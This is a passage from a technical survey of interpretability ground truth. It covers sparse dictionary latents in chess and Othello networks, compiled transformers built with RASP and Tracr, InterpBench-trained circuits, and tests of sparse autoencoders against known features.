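*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to match latents to chess tactics. It studies only the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines the network with a search through possible moves. The network, a 15-layer transformer called BT4, solved 93% of the paper's checkmate puzzles without any search.

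BT4 receives the board position instead of a list of moves, with one token for each square, so piece locations don't test what it has learned. For example, one latent in its first layer fires on the opponent's knights with perfect precision and recall, but the input already specifies where those knights are.

Lin and colleagues trained sparse substitutes for the neurons and attention heads in every layer to follow the computation from one layer to the next.

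The substitute for the neurons is a transcoder, the kind of dictionary that Zhang also used on 6×6 Othello. It receives the same input x as the neuron layer and learns to predict that layer's output y:

f = TopK(E x + c)

ŷ = D f + b

Each latent therefore links a pattern in the layer's input to a change the layer makes. Each transcoder had 16,384 latents, with 30 active on each square.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the attention heads, which carry information between squares. A BT4 layer has 32 heads, each of which may carry several kinds of information at once. Lorsa uses 16,384 much simpler heads and again keeps 30 per square. Each of these acts as a latent. It reads one number from every square, adds the numbers up with different weights, and writes the total along a single direction. Its strength on square i is

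zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the activation on square j, w is the direction that the latent reads, and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that square i gives to square j. Suppose a latent reads 2 from a bishop on d3 and 0 from every other square. If h7 gives d3 a weight of 0.9, the latent's strength on h7 is 1.8, all of it from d3. Researchers can therefore see which squares made the latent fire, as well as where it fired.

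The substitutes approximate the outputs they imitate, so some of the network's computation is missing from the latents. Each substitute explained more than 60% of the variance in those outputs, but the ones for attention did less well in the middle layers.

### Checking latents against written rules

Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored latents and ordinary neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations were. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa latents 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The Lorsa latents might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares they drew on. The latents clearly looked more coherent than the neurons, but a pattern in a few strong examples may not hold in general.

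Lin and colleagues therefore tested some latents against written rules. They looked at the squares where a latent was most active and wrote down what these had in common as a condition, such as "one of the player's pawns can capture the opponent's piece on this square". They counted a latent as on when it exceeded 10% of its maximum strength, and calculated its precision and recall. The table gives some of the results.

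| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square where the opponent's rook or queen could give check within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A square of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| The player's rook or queen, about to be lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
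| A square where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

High precision with low recall means the rule is broader than the latent. The latent for the king's colour never fires on a square of the wrong colour, but it stays off on more than 90% of the right ones, so something else must also determine when it fires. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents. This is plausible, but to confirm it we would need to find the narrower conditions. Until then, we know that the rule holds when the latent fires, but the latent may represent something else.

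The tactical latents have some of the lowest precision figures, although the paper's caption describes precision as consistently high, particularly for rare tactical patterns. Five of the six have a precision between 64.5% and 83.5%, below the 95% that board reconstruction requires. These figures are probably still far above chance, because few squares satisfy such rules. The test also counts weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. However, the rule for one latent requires only a check, although the latent supposedly marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate.

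Four of the rules compare latents in the last layer not with the board but with the network's own output, either its preferred move or its estimate of who is winning. One latent fires on the destination square of the preferred move with 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. Another marks the square that the piece leaves, with 88.0% precision but only 1.7% recall. These two latents track the network's preferred move, and they could score just as well if that move were a blunder.

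The paper lists only 21 of about 490,000 latents, chosen as interpretable examples, so the results cannot show how common such latents are. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, avoided this selection. They trained a transcoder on two layers of Maia-3, a newer network for predicting human moves, and annotated the first 20 latents from each layer. The order of latents is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample for those layers. They reported many latents for tactics such as forks and pins, but did not measure precision or recall. Applying written rules to a sample like this would show how much of a dictionary the rules can describe.

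Lin and colleagues also edited latents to see whether the network's moves changed as the rules would predict. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%. One Lorsa latent marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. This supports their reading of the latent, at least in this position.

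### Can latents detect illegal moves?

Cao and colleagues tested whether they could tell from OthelloGPT's activations that a move had broken the rules. They distinguished moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the other player.

Their detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z moves from one turn to the next:

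dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The usual distance varies during a game, so the researchers compare each step with the average for that move number in legal games. Steps after an illegal move tend to be unusually short. The detector therefore compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it, and gives a higher score if the later ones are shorter.

Cao and colleagues tested the detector on 500 games, replacing one move in each, once with an illegal move and once with another legal one. On the raw activations, its overall AUROC was about 0.68. It was better at detecting moves that trapped nothing (0.76) than moves onto occupied squares (0.60). With a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of error, it missed about a third of illegal moves and wrongly flagged about a third of legal ones.

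Even with the best dictionary's latents in place of raw activations, the distance measure reached an AUROC of only about 0.75. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves scored 0.94 on its own test games, so most of the information about legality is linearly readable, and the distance measure captures only part of it.

The dictionary's advantage over raw activations does not show that any latent tracks a rule. The detector combines the changes in all 8,192 latents, so many small changes could produce the same score as a large change in one latent for illegal moves. There is also little reason to expect such a latent, since the SAEs learned from ordinary games, which should contain no illegal moves. Scoring each latent separately as a detector of each kind of violation would test this more directly.

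The chess property for legal destination squares gives better evidence about single latents. Its coverage was 0.63, compared with 0.45 for the random network, so some of ChessGPT's latents partly track where the player may move.

### From threats to plans

A plan involves future positions, so labels for the current board are not enough. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for latents for plans by comparing good and bad continuations from the same position. Good continuations were the moves that a Leela network preferred, so the labels again came from the network rather than the rules of chess.

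Each input to the SAE combined the activation for the starting position with the activation for a later position, reached by either a good or a bad continuation. Poupart divided the latents into a common group, c, and a differentiating group, d, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the good and bad continuations, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero when the common latents have the same values for both continuations. The second is zero when no differentiating latent is active for both. Ideally, the common latents would describe the starting position, and the differentiating latents would describe what makes one continuation better.

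As a sanity check, Poupart trained probes on each group of latents to tell good continuations from bad ones. Precision was 0.575 with the differentiating latents and 0.541 with the common ones. If good and bad continuations were equally frequent, guessing would give 0.5, so neither group carried much information about which continuation was better. Poupart writes that the common latents did better, which contradicts the paper's table.

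Other checks found latents tied to a single square or to one sequence of moves. The two examples Poupart picked by hand seem to represent piece protection and threats by a rook. Both are visible in a single board position, so they are not evidence of latents for plans.

Forced checkmates are an exception, because a search can establish which later moves matter. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported that Leela's network looks ahead without search, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. Lin and colleagues found a similar case in which BT4 sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare checkmate by a rook on h4. The latents that influenced the sacrifice included several for a rook attack on h4, the square of the second move.

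Most plans do not lead to a forced win. In another position, BT4's top move was a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that kept White's advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest, based on the latents involved, that the move opens a column for a rook, prepares a queen attack and helps to develop a bishop. An engine can confirm that the move is good, and anyone can see that it opens the column, but neither check shows that these effects are why the network picked the move.

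The network may also use ideas that people have no words for. Without search, BT4 won all five games against the strongest of the three raters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network, so a list of these concepts may describe those layers poorly.

Jiao and colleagues left multi-move planning out of their 172 concepts because it depends on more than the current board. The rules of chess can define a pin but not the plan that a strong network is following.

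## What is a compiled transformer, and what is known about its circuit?

The program behind a compiled transformer determines both its variables and its circuit, meaning the parts that do the computation and the connections between them. Researchers therefore don't have to guess the variables, as they do when studying how a trained game network chooses a move.

### A programming language for transformers

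*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), the programming language that most of this work uses. RASP programs work on sequences with one entry per token. For the input "hello", the built-in sequence "tokens" is h, e, l, l, o and "indices" is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Programs build new sequences from these with two kinds of instruction.

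An elementwise operation computes each entry from entries at the same position. For example, multiplying the indices of "hello" by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Elementwise operations correspond to MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the transformer's neurons and process each token position separately.

A select-aggregate pair moves information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares a sequence of keys k with a sequence of queries q, using a yes-or-no condition p, and produces a grid:

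S(i, j) = 1 if p(kⱼ, qᵢ) holds, and 0 otherwise

Aggregate then averages the values v that each row has selected:

aggregate(S, v)ᵢ = Σⱼ S(i, j) vⱼ / Σⱼ S(i, j)

If the rows of the grid are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 10, 15, 20. A row that selects nothing gives a default value, usually 0. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

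Weiss and colleagues used RASP to predict how many layers and heads a task needs, and left generating actual weights to others. They trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. On seven of them, the best run was more than 99.5% accurate, but the trained attention patterns resembled the RASP program's in only a couple of cases. For sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needed did just as well, apparently by counting how often each token occurred. A trained transformer may therefore do a task differently from the RASP program written for it.

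### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that produces the weights. It works in six steps:

1. Trace the program. Tracr draws a graph with one node per operation, starting from the tokens and indices and ending at the output.
2. List the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are.
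3. Translate each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block and a select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr does this with rules of thumb, which give a correct order but sometimes use more layers than necessary.
5. Assemble the model. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others and reserved for it from the first layer to the last.
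6. Write out the weight matrices, merging blocks that run in parallel.

The programmer also decides how to encode each variable. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number. The choice is partly forced, because Tracr's attention heads can compare only categorical variables, while averaging over several positions requires a numerical one. The MLP blocks are lookup tables for categorical variables, while for numerical ones they divide the input range into small intervals and give an output for each.

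Tracr places a marker at the beginning of every input. A RASP program can select no positions at all, but a real attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the positions it can see. When the program selects nothing, the head can put its weight on the marker without affecting the result.

### One program in full

The standard example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

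is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, ≤)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

With a vocabulary of a, b and x and inputs of at most four tokens, the residual stream needs 11 dimensions. Four encode which token is present (a, b, x or the marker), four encode its position, one holds the constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The version in Lindner and colleagues' paper has a larger vocabulary and uses 14 dimensions.

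The program averages is_x, so is_x has to be numerical. On inputs this short, frac_prevs could take seven values (0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1), so a categorical encoding would need seven dimensions instead of one.

On the input "a x b x", the layers do the following:

- Attention layer 1 does nothing.
- MLP layer 1 reads the dimension for the token x and writes 1 into the is_x dimension at the second and fourth tokens.
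- Attention layer 2 has one head, which compares positions, averages is_x over the current and earlier tokens, and writes the result into the frac_prevs dimension.
- MLP layer 2 does nothing, and the network reads its output from frac_prevs.

| Token | is_x after MLP layer 1 | Tokens the head selects | frac_prevs after attention layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | a | 0 |
| x | 1 | a, x | 1/2 |
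| b | 0 | a, x, b | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | a, x, b, x | 1/2 |

The head selects positions using a matrix that Tracr sets without training. The matrix contains a 1 for each pair of positions in which the key is no later than the query (ten 1s for four positions), and a ½ that links the constant dimension to the marker. Tracr multiplies the matrix by 100, so from the position of "b" the tokens a, x and b each score 100, the marker scores 50, and the final x scores 0. The softmax function then gives each position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The three selected tokens get a third each, and the marker gets a negligible e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) times as much as each of them. A second matrix reads is_x from the selected tokens and writes the average value, (0 + 1 + 0)/3, into frac_prevs.

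The program needs one MLP layer followed by one attention layer. Transformers of this type start with attention and alternate between the two, so the compiled network has four layers, two of which do nothing.

### What the answer key contains

For a network like this, researchers know every variable the program uses, which dimensions hold it, which component writes it and which components read it. In this one, MLP layer 1 reads the token dimension for x and writes is_x. The head in attention layer 2 then reads is_x and writes frac_prevs, with the position dimensions determining its attention weights.

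The key also lets us predict the effect of any edit. Changing is_x from 1 to 0 at the second token, just before attention layer 2, changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Erasing the token dimension for x at the same point doesn't change the output, because no later layer reads that dimension. A linear probe could detect "this token is x" equally well from either dimension, but the key shows that only is_x still affects the output.

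The output alone would not reveal any of this, because different programs can compute the same function. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". One computes the answer directly from the two tokens, and the other first checks each condition separately. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible inputs of up to four tokens.

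Lžičař then tested how well the intermediate variables could be identified from their effects. The test was to remove two of the compiler's directions at each intermediate step and find which pairs of directions, turned up or down, could account for the change in the network's output. The compiler's own pair explained the change exactly, and every incorrect pair of named variables had a relative error of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs came close, with errors between 0.009 and 0.058. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. The compiler's record is therefore useful because even an intervention can leave the directions uncertain.

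### What is artificial about it

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and a person can read the variables directly from the stream's values. Most of the weights are zero. Heads divide their attention evenly among the selected tokens and ignore the rest. Each network does one task and gives a definite answer, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token.

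Tracr also simplifies the transformer itself by leaving out normalisation, the step in which a language model rescales the residual stream before each layer. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), the scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. With normalisation, an is_x of 1 might reach the next layer as 0.02 in one place and as 5 in another, so a circuit that relies on exact values would fail.

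Researchers disagree somewhat about what failure on a compiled network shows about a method. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure counts against it. They consider compiled networks suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues also call success a minimum bar, but point out that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. Sparse autoencoders may be one such method, since a compiled network has few features and no superposition.

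### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by forcing their variables to share dimensions. They put a matrix W between the layers and the residual stream. If the original stream has D dimensions and the compressed one has d, then W has D rows and d columns. Whatever a layer writes, h, enters the stream as hW, and a later layer reads it back as

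ĥ = h W Wᵀ

Each row of W is the direction that now represents one of the original dimensions. If the rows for two variables overlap, the variables interfere with each other, as features in superposition do. The researchers froze all the other weights and trained W to minimise

loss = output error + Σ (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

with the sum running over the layers. The second term is there to keep the compressed network computing the same steps as the program.

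For the program that computes the fraction of x's, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. With 8 dimensions, the token x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own directions. The directions for the token x and is_x did overlap, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the two carrying nearly the same information. The network dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses, and stored the positions along overlapping directions. The overlap among positions fits earlier toy models of superposition, since only one position is active for any token.

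In principle, compressing a compiled transformer gives researchers a network with superposition and a list of its true feature directions. The list is only reliable if the compressed network still follows the program, and one compressed sorting network encoded a variable differently from its program.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Another approach is to train an ordinary transformer from scratch while forcing it to use the compiled network's circuit. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers trained this way. Of these, 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

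Before training, the researchers match each MLP layer in the compiled circuit to the new network's MLP layer at the same depth, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head at the same depth. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no counterpart in the circuit.

The training relies on interchange interventions. The researchers run a network on a base input b but replace the activation of one component, V, with the value it has on another input, the source s. Int(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of network M after this swap. If C is the compiled network, N the network in training and y(b) the correct output for b, the method reduces three losses:

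interchange loss = Loss(Int(C, b, s, V), Int(N, b, s, V′))

strictness loss = Loss(y(b), Int(N, b, s, U))

behaviour loss = Loss(y(b), N(b))

V′ is the component of N that matches V, and U is a component with no match in the circuit.

In the program for the fraction of x's, is_x is 1, 0, 0, 0 on the source input "x a a a". Swapping those values into the compiled network as it runs on the base input "a x b x" changes its output from 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The interchange loss trains the new network to give the same altered output when the researchers swap the activation of its matching MLP layer. The strictness loss trains it to keep its original output when they swap the activation of an unmatched head. The behaviour loss trains it to give the correct output when they swap nothing.

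Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an existing training method. Without it, training never tests the unmatched components, so they can affect the output, and some did in networks trained the old way. In the 17 models trained with the strictness loss that the researchers examined in detail, swapping these components' activations had almost no effect on the output. The models' weights also looked much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the weights of Tracr models do.

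In one model, swapping any unmatched component had no measurable effect, but half of these components changed at least 75% of the outputs when the researchers set them to zero. This can happen because the training allows an unmatched component to add the same constant on every input, which zeroing removes and swapping does not. A constant carries no information about the input, so the circuit can still account for how the output depends on the input. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, and add that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

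### How precisely is the trained circuit known?

The answer key for these trained networks is coarser than Tracr's because it identifies heads and MLP layers but not directions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) traced 163 components in 84 of the networks back to the program variables they implement. In the network for the fraction of x's, the MLP in the first layer detects x and one head in the second layer does the averaging. The circuits average fewer than two components and have at most ten. The key is coarser still for the model that completes sentences with a name, where it matches each step to a whole layer rather than to a specific head.

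We therefore know that the first MLP layer's output must carry is_x, but not which direction carries it or whether several do. Researchers can calculate is_x for any input, so they could look for the direction with a linear probe, but they would then be relying on a probe, as they do with the board-game models. Gupta and colleagues suggest matching variables to subspaces instead of heads in future networks. They did not test sparse autoencoders, because each network does one task and has too few features.

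The method also does not work for every program. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and kept only the 8 networks that passed their check. So the networks available for testing are the ones whose circuits were easiest to train.

### Newer compilers and collections

Most of the extra programs come from TracrBench, a collection of 121 RASP programs with compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer had a language model write as many of them as it could and wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs contain about six RASP operations, and the longest has 43.

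In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) collected different solutions to the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used the InterpBench method to train 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Researchers can use such a collection to check whether a method finds the mechanism or only something that correlates with the right answer.

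*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a newer compiler, adds loops by using the same weights in every layer, so the network repeats a step until it finishes. It also replaces Tracr's large lookup tables with a list of only the rules that apply. With a lookup table, checking whether a string of N symbols is in a dictionary would take Kᴺ entries for K possible symbols, which quickly becomes impractical. ALTA still gives each categorical value its own dimension and leaves out normalisation, so its networks are about as artificial as Tracr's. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) is more expressive and compiles any Turing machine, a general model of a computer, into a transformer or a recurrent network.

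In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), large language models read a game's rules and source code, choose what each hidden unit of a network should compute, and set the weights to match. One of the resulting networks uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. The record of what each unit does is the language model's design notes, which are less dependable than a compiler's output.

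Other work puts compiled programs into real language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce the internal steps of a Tracr network. Sah wrote arithmetic circuits directly into two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, without training, and designed the circuits to work despite normalisation. The models got 99.17% and 100% of six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication problems right, and could still write ordinary text. Each model therefore contains a known circuit and also handles language. But Sah made room for the circuits by adding 1,140 dimensions to one model's residual stream and 2,555 to the other's, so they do not share dimensions with the features the models had learned.

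## What have compiled transformers shown about dictionaries?

Compiled transformers have shown very little about dictionaries so far. We know their variables more completely than those of any board-game network, but few researchers have trained SAEs on compiled transformers, and those who have did not report whether single latents match the program's variables. The main obstacle is that compiled networks are too tidy to have the problem dictionaries are meant to solve.

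### Nothing to disentangle

Every variable in an uncompressed Tracr network has its own dimensions, so the coordinate axes form a correct dictionary before any training. An SAE that found these axes would pass a sanity check, but that would not show it can recover features in superposition.

A learned dictionary might not find a compiled transformer's variables, however. In the network that computes the fraction of x's so far, the token dimension for x and the variable is_x are both 1 at every x and both 0 everywhere else after the first MLP layer. The sparsity penalty favours a single latent pointing halfway between them, which reconstructs both exactly. This latent would have an F1 score of 1 for is_x, but its direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. Switching it off would erase both values, although only is_x still affects the output. No method that uses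 only these activations could separate the two, because their values are always equal. A test on compiled networks therefore has to measure a latent's direction separately from when it fires.

### Google DeepMind's attempt

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for networks with known features on which to test SAEs quickly, and described the results in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The team began with the toy models in which Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated superposition. SAEs usually recovered the features perfectly, and their performance changed abruptly once the dictionary reached the true number of features. The team had never seen such a clean change in a language model and decided that the toy models were too simple.

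It then tried compressed Tracr networks but abandoned them without publishing any SAE scores, mainly because it was uncertain whether the compressed networks still ran their programs.

In the scheme of Lindner and colleagues, every layer writes through the same compression matrix W and reads through its transpose. The DeepMind team found this artificial, but looser schemes give the network room to learn a different algorithm. If layers can read through a separate matrix V, a later layer receives

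ĥ = h W Vᵀ

and training can choose W and V so that they mix the variables. In the fraction-of-x network, they could deliver the token dimension for x to the attention head in place of is_x. The output would still be correct, but the first MLP layer would no longer matter, and the answer key would be wrong.

Another problem with the original scheme was that when a program's output was a category, W often stretched one direction far more than the others, even though the program did not require it. The team attributed this to larger outputs making the network more confident, which lowers its loss.

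The team also doubted the published example, the fraction-of-x network compressed from 14 dimensions to just above 6. After inspecting such networks by hand, the team was not convinced that they followed the program. It argued that in a sense they could not, because the program solves the task perfectly and they no longer did. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a network that carried out every step of the program with a little interference would also make small errors. Interchange interventions on the program's variables would be a better test.

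Much of the saving may not have come from superposition, since compression can also drop information that the program doesn't need. Google DeepMind published this work as notes that didn't meet its standard for a paper, and expected some of them to be wrong.

### Does a single task leave room for superposition?

The team also had a more general reason to expect compression to fail:

1. Two variables can share dimensions cheaply only if the network seldom uses them at the same time.
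2. An algorithm uses its variables together.
3. A Tracr network runs one algorithm on every input.
4. Its variables therefore gain little from superposition. A language model has many tasks, and can overlap the circuits for tasks that seldom occur together.

For example, suppose the directions for variables x and y have a cosine similarity of 0.3, so a layer reading x gets x + 0.3y. If one calculation uses both variables, the reading is wrong whenever y is active. The overlap does no harm if y belongs to a task that never runs alongside x's task, because y is then zero whenever x matters.

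An algorithm may not use everything it stores at the same time. A categorical variable with 1,000 possible values would be very sparse even in a network with one task, because only one of its 1,000 dimensions is active at a given token. Token positions are a small-scale example, and they overlapped in Lindner and colleagues' compressed network. The argument that everything is used at once therefore applies to different variables that a calculation combines, but not to alternative values of one variable. Existing programs offer little sparsity of this kind because they mostly have small vocabularies and short inputs.

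A later experiment supports the team's conclusion. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to measure how much superposition a network has, including compressed Tracr networks that reverse or sort a list. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation strength across many inputs, and from these shares the number of "effective features":

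F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives the number of features per dimension, and Bereska and colleagues count anything above 1 as superposition.

The two uncompressed networks each had 45 dimensions, but one had only about 12 effective features and the other about 10. Compression raised the ratio of effective features to dimensions from about 0.3 to about 1, and further compression made performance collapse. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because the inputs were not sparse.

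The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer in toy models. But it gives little weight to rare latents, so a network can have some overlapping directions and still score below 1. F also comes out too low if the SAE merges two variables, as it might with is_x and the token x. Because F only counts latents, it would be the same whether or not any of them matched a variable in the program.

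### A perfect score on an easy test

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) did report a perfect score with SAEs on Tracr networks, but the score was for finding circuits, meaning the attention heads that a model uses for a task. They trained an SAE on the heads' outputs for a few examples that the model could complete correctly and a few similar ones that had no correct answer. For each head and example, they recorded only the strongest latent. They then counted how many different latents each head had on the answerable examples but never on the unanswerable ones, and predicted that heads with high counts belonged to the circuit.

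With fixed settings, this method had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.92 on three circuits that other researchers found by hand in trained language models. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on four Tracr programs, which reverse a list, compute what fraction of the tokens so far are a given token, sort a list, and sort a list by frequency.

In the Tracr test, O'Neill and Bui tried to identify which parts of each head (its queries, keys and values) contribute to what the network writes to the residual stream. A compiled network always runs its program, so it produces no bad examples on its own. The researchers made some by editing the network's internal vectors. If a part's compiled weights were all zero, they added random noise to its vector; otherwise, they replaced the vector with zeros.

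The correct answers could therefore be read directly from the examples. Parts that belonged to the circuit varied on the good examples and were zero on the bad ones, while unused parts did the opposite. A much simpler check, whether a part's vector is ever non-zero on an ordinary input, should also score 1.0 without an SAE. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the task is relatively simple because they corrupted the activations directly.

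The score also does not depend on what the latents represent. A latent that mixed is_x with the token's position would help identify a head just as well as one that tracked is_x alone. The method worked best with fewer latents than dimensions, so the SAEs were not typical dictionaries.

### Other networks with known parts

Developers of newer methods have mostly turned to other sources of ground truth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid the shortage of features by generating artificial activations from more than 16,000 known features, but no network uses those features to compute anything.

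Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Ideally, the network needs only a few of these pieces on any one input. Compiled networks would suit this method well because the compiler records what each weight is for, but the method's developers have tested it on small trained networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy settings with only small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) then introduced a version that needs less compute and identified the mechanisms in toy models more accurately.

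*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended this version to transformers. The test network had two attention layers and learned to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat whatever followed it. This takes two steps, one in each layer, and the method recovered both. It used a single piece for five of the six query, key and value matrices and 11 pieces for the sixth. However, Christensen and Smith point out that the ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers. A transformer compiled from a program for the same task would have a known ground truth.

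When a model's true mechanisms are unknown, researchers can check only whether a method's results are consistent. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposed a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. It found 77 pieces when it analyzed two code completions together, and 69 of them closely matched pieces from one or both of the separate analyses. This consistency makes the pieces seem less arbitrary, but the same errors could appear in each analysis.

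Korznikov and colleagues ran the most informative test of SAEs and transcoders against known directions. They used their trained network in which only eight neurons per layer fire at a time. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so an MLP layer's output is always a sum of at most eight vectors from a known list of 8,192. The vectors have only 256 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The SAE and the transcoder each had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time, so either could in principle have matched the list exactly.

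The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest latent was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. With random directions, the closest of 8,192 would have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with two other designs. Its advantage probably comes from learning to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, which determines which neurons fire. The SAE receives only the output, and sets of vectors other than the true ones can add up to nearly the same output. The ground truth here consists only of vectors, because nobody wrote a program that defines what each neuron means.

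### What a fair compiled test would need

Each InterpBench network does only one task, so it has too few features for testing SAEs. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits in each network and matching variables to sets of directions instead of whole heads.

Training a network on several tasks can encourage superposition. The tasks should occasionally occur together, because if they never do, the network can store two variables along exactly the same direction, and an SAE could not separate them. In 2024, researchers building on InterpBench trained small networks in which several known circuits run through the same MLP layer, with a token at the start of each input to indicate the task. They ran out of time before training SAEs or checking whether any neuron served more than one task.

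That check matters because superposition can fail to appear where researchers expect it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), critics later argued that the network mostly exploited a term that mixed its inputs, rather than computing in superposition. Training it with a loss based on the fourth power of the errors, instead of the square, produced a network that did compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) explains how that network works and proposes it as a ground truth for testing other methods. For a compiled network, the equivalent check is to count the variables that the program still uses, confirm that they outnumber the dimensions, and measure how much their directions overlap.

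Researchers also need to confirm that the network still runs the program. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until swapping the activations of matched heads and MLP layers had the predicted effect in every validation test. An SAE test would need the same check for single directions. Without it, if an SAE missed is_x, researchers could not tell whether the SAE had failed or the network had stopped using is_x. The directions should also come from the network's construction, not from a later search, because Lžičař found that some random directions explain an intervention's effects almost as well as the true ones.

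A good control would be to train another SAE on the same network before compression. If that SAE found a variable that the SAE trained on the compressed network missed, superposition would be the likely cause. If both missed it, the cause would be something else, such as two variables that always occur together.

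## How close do these tests come to the one physiology gave image coding?

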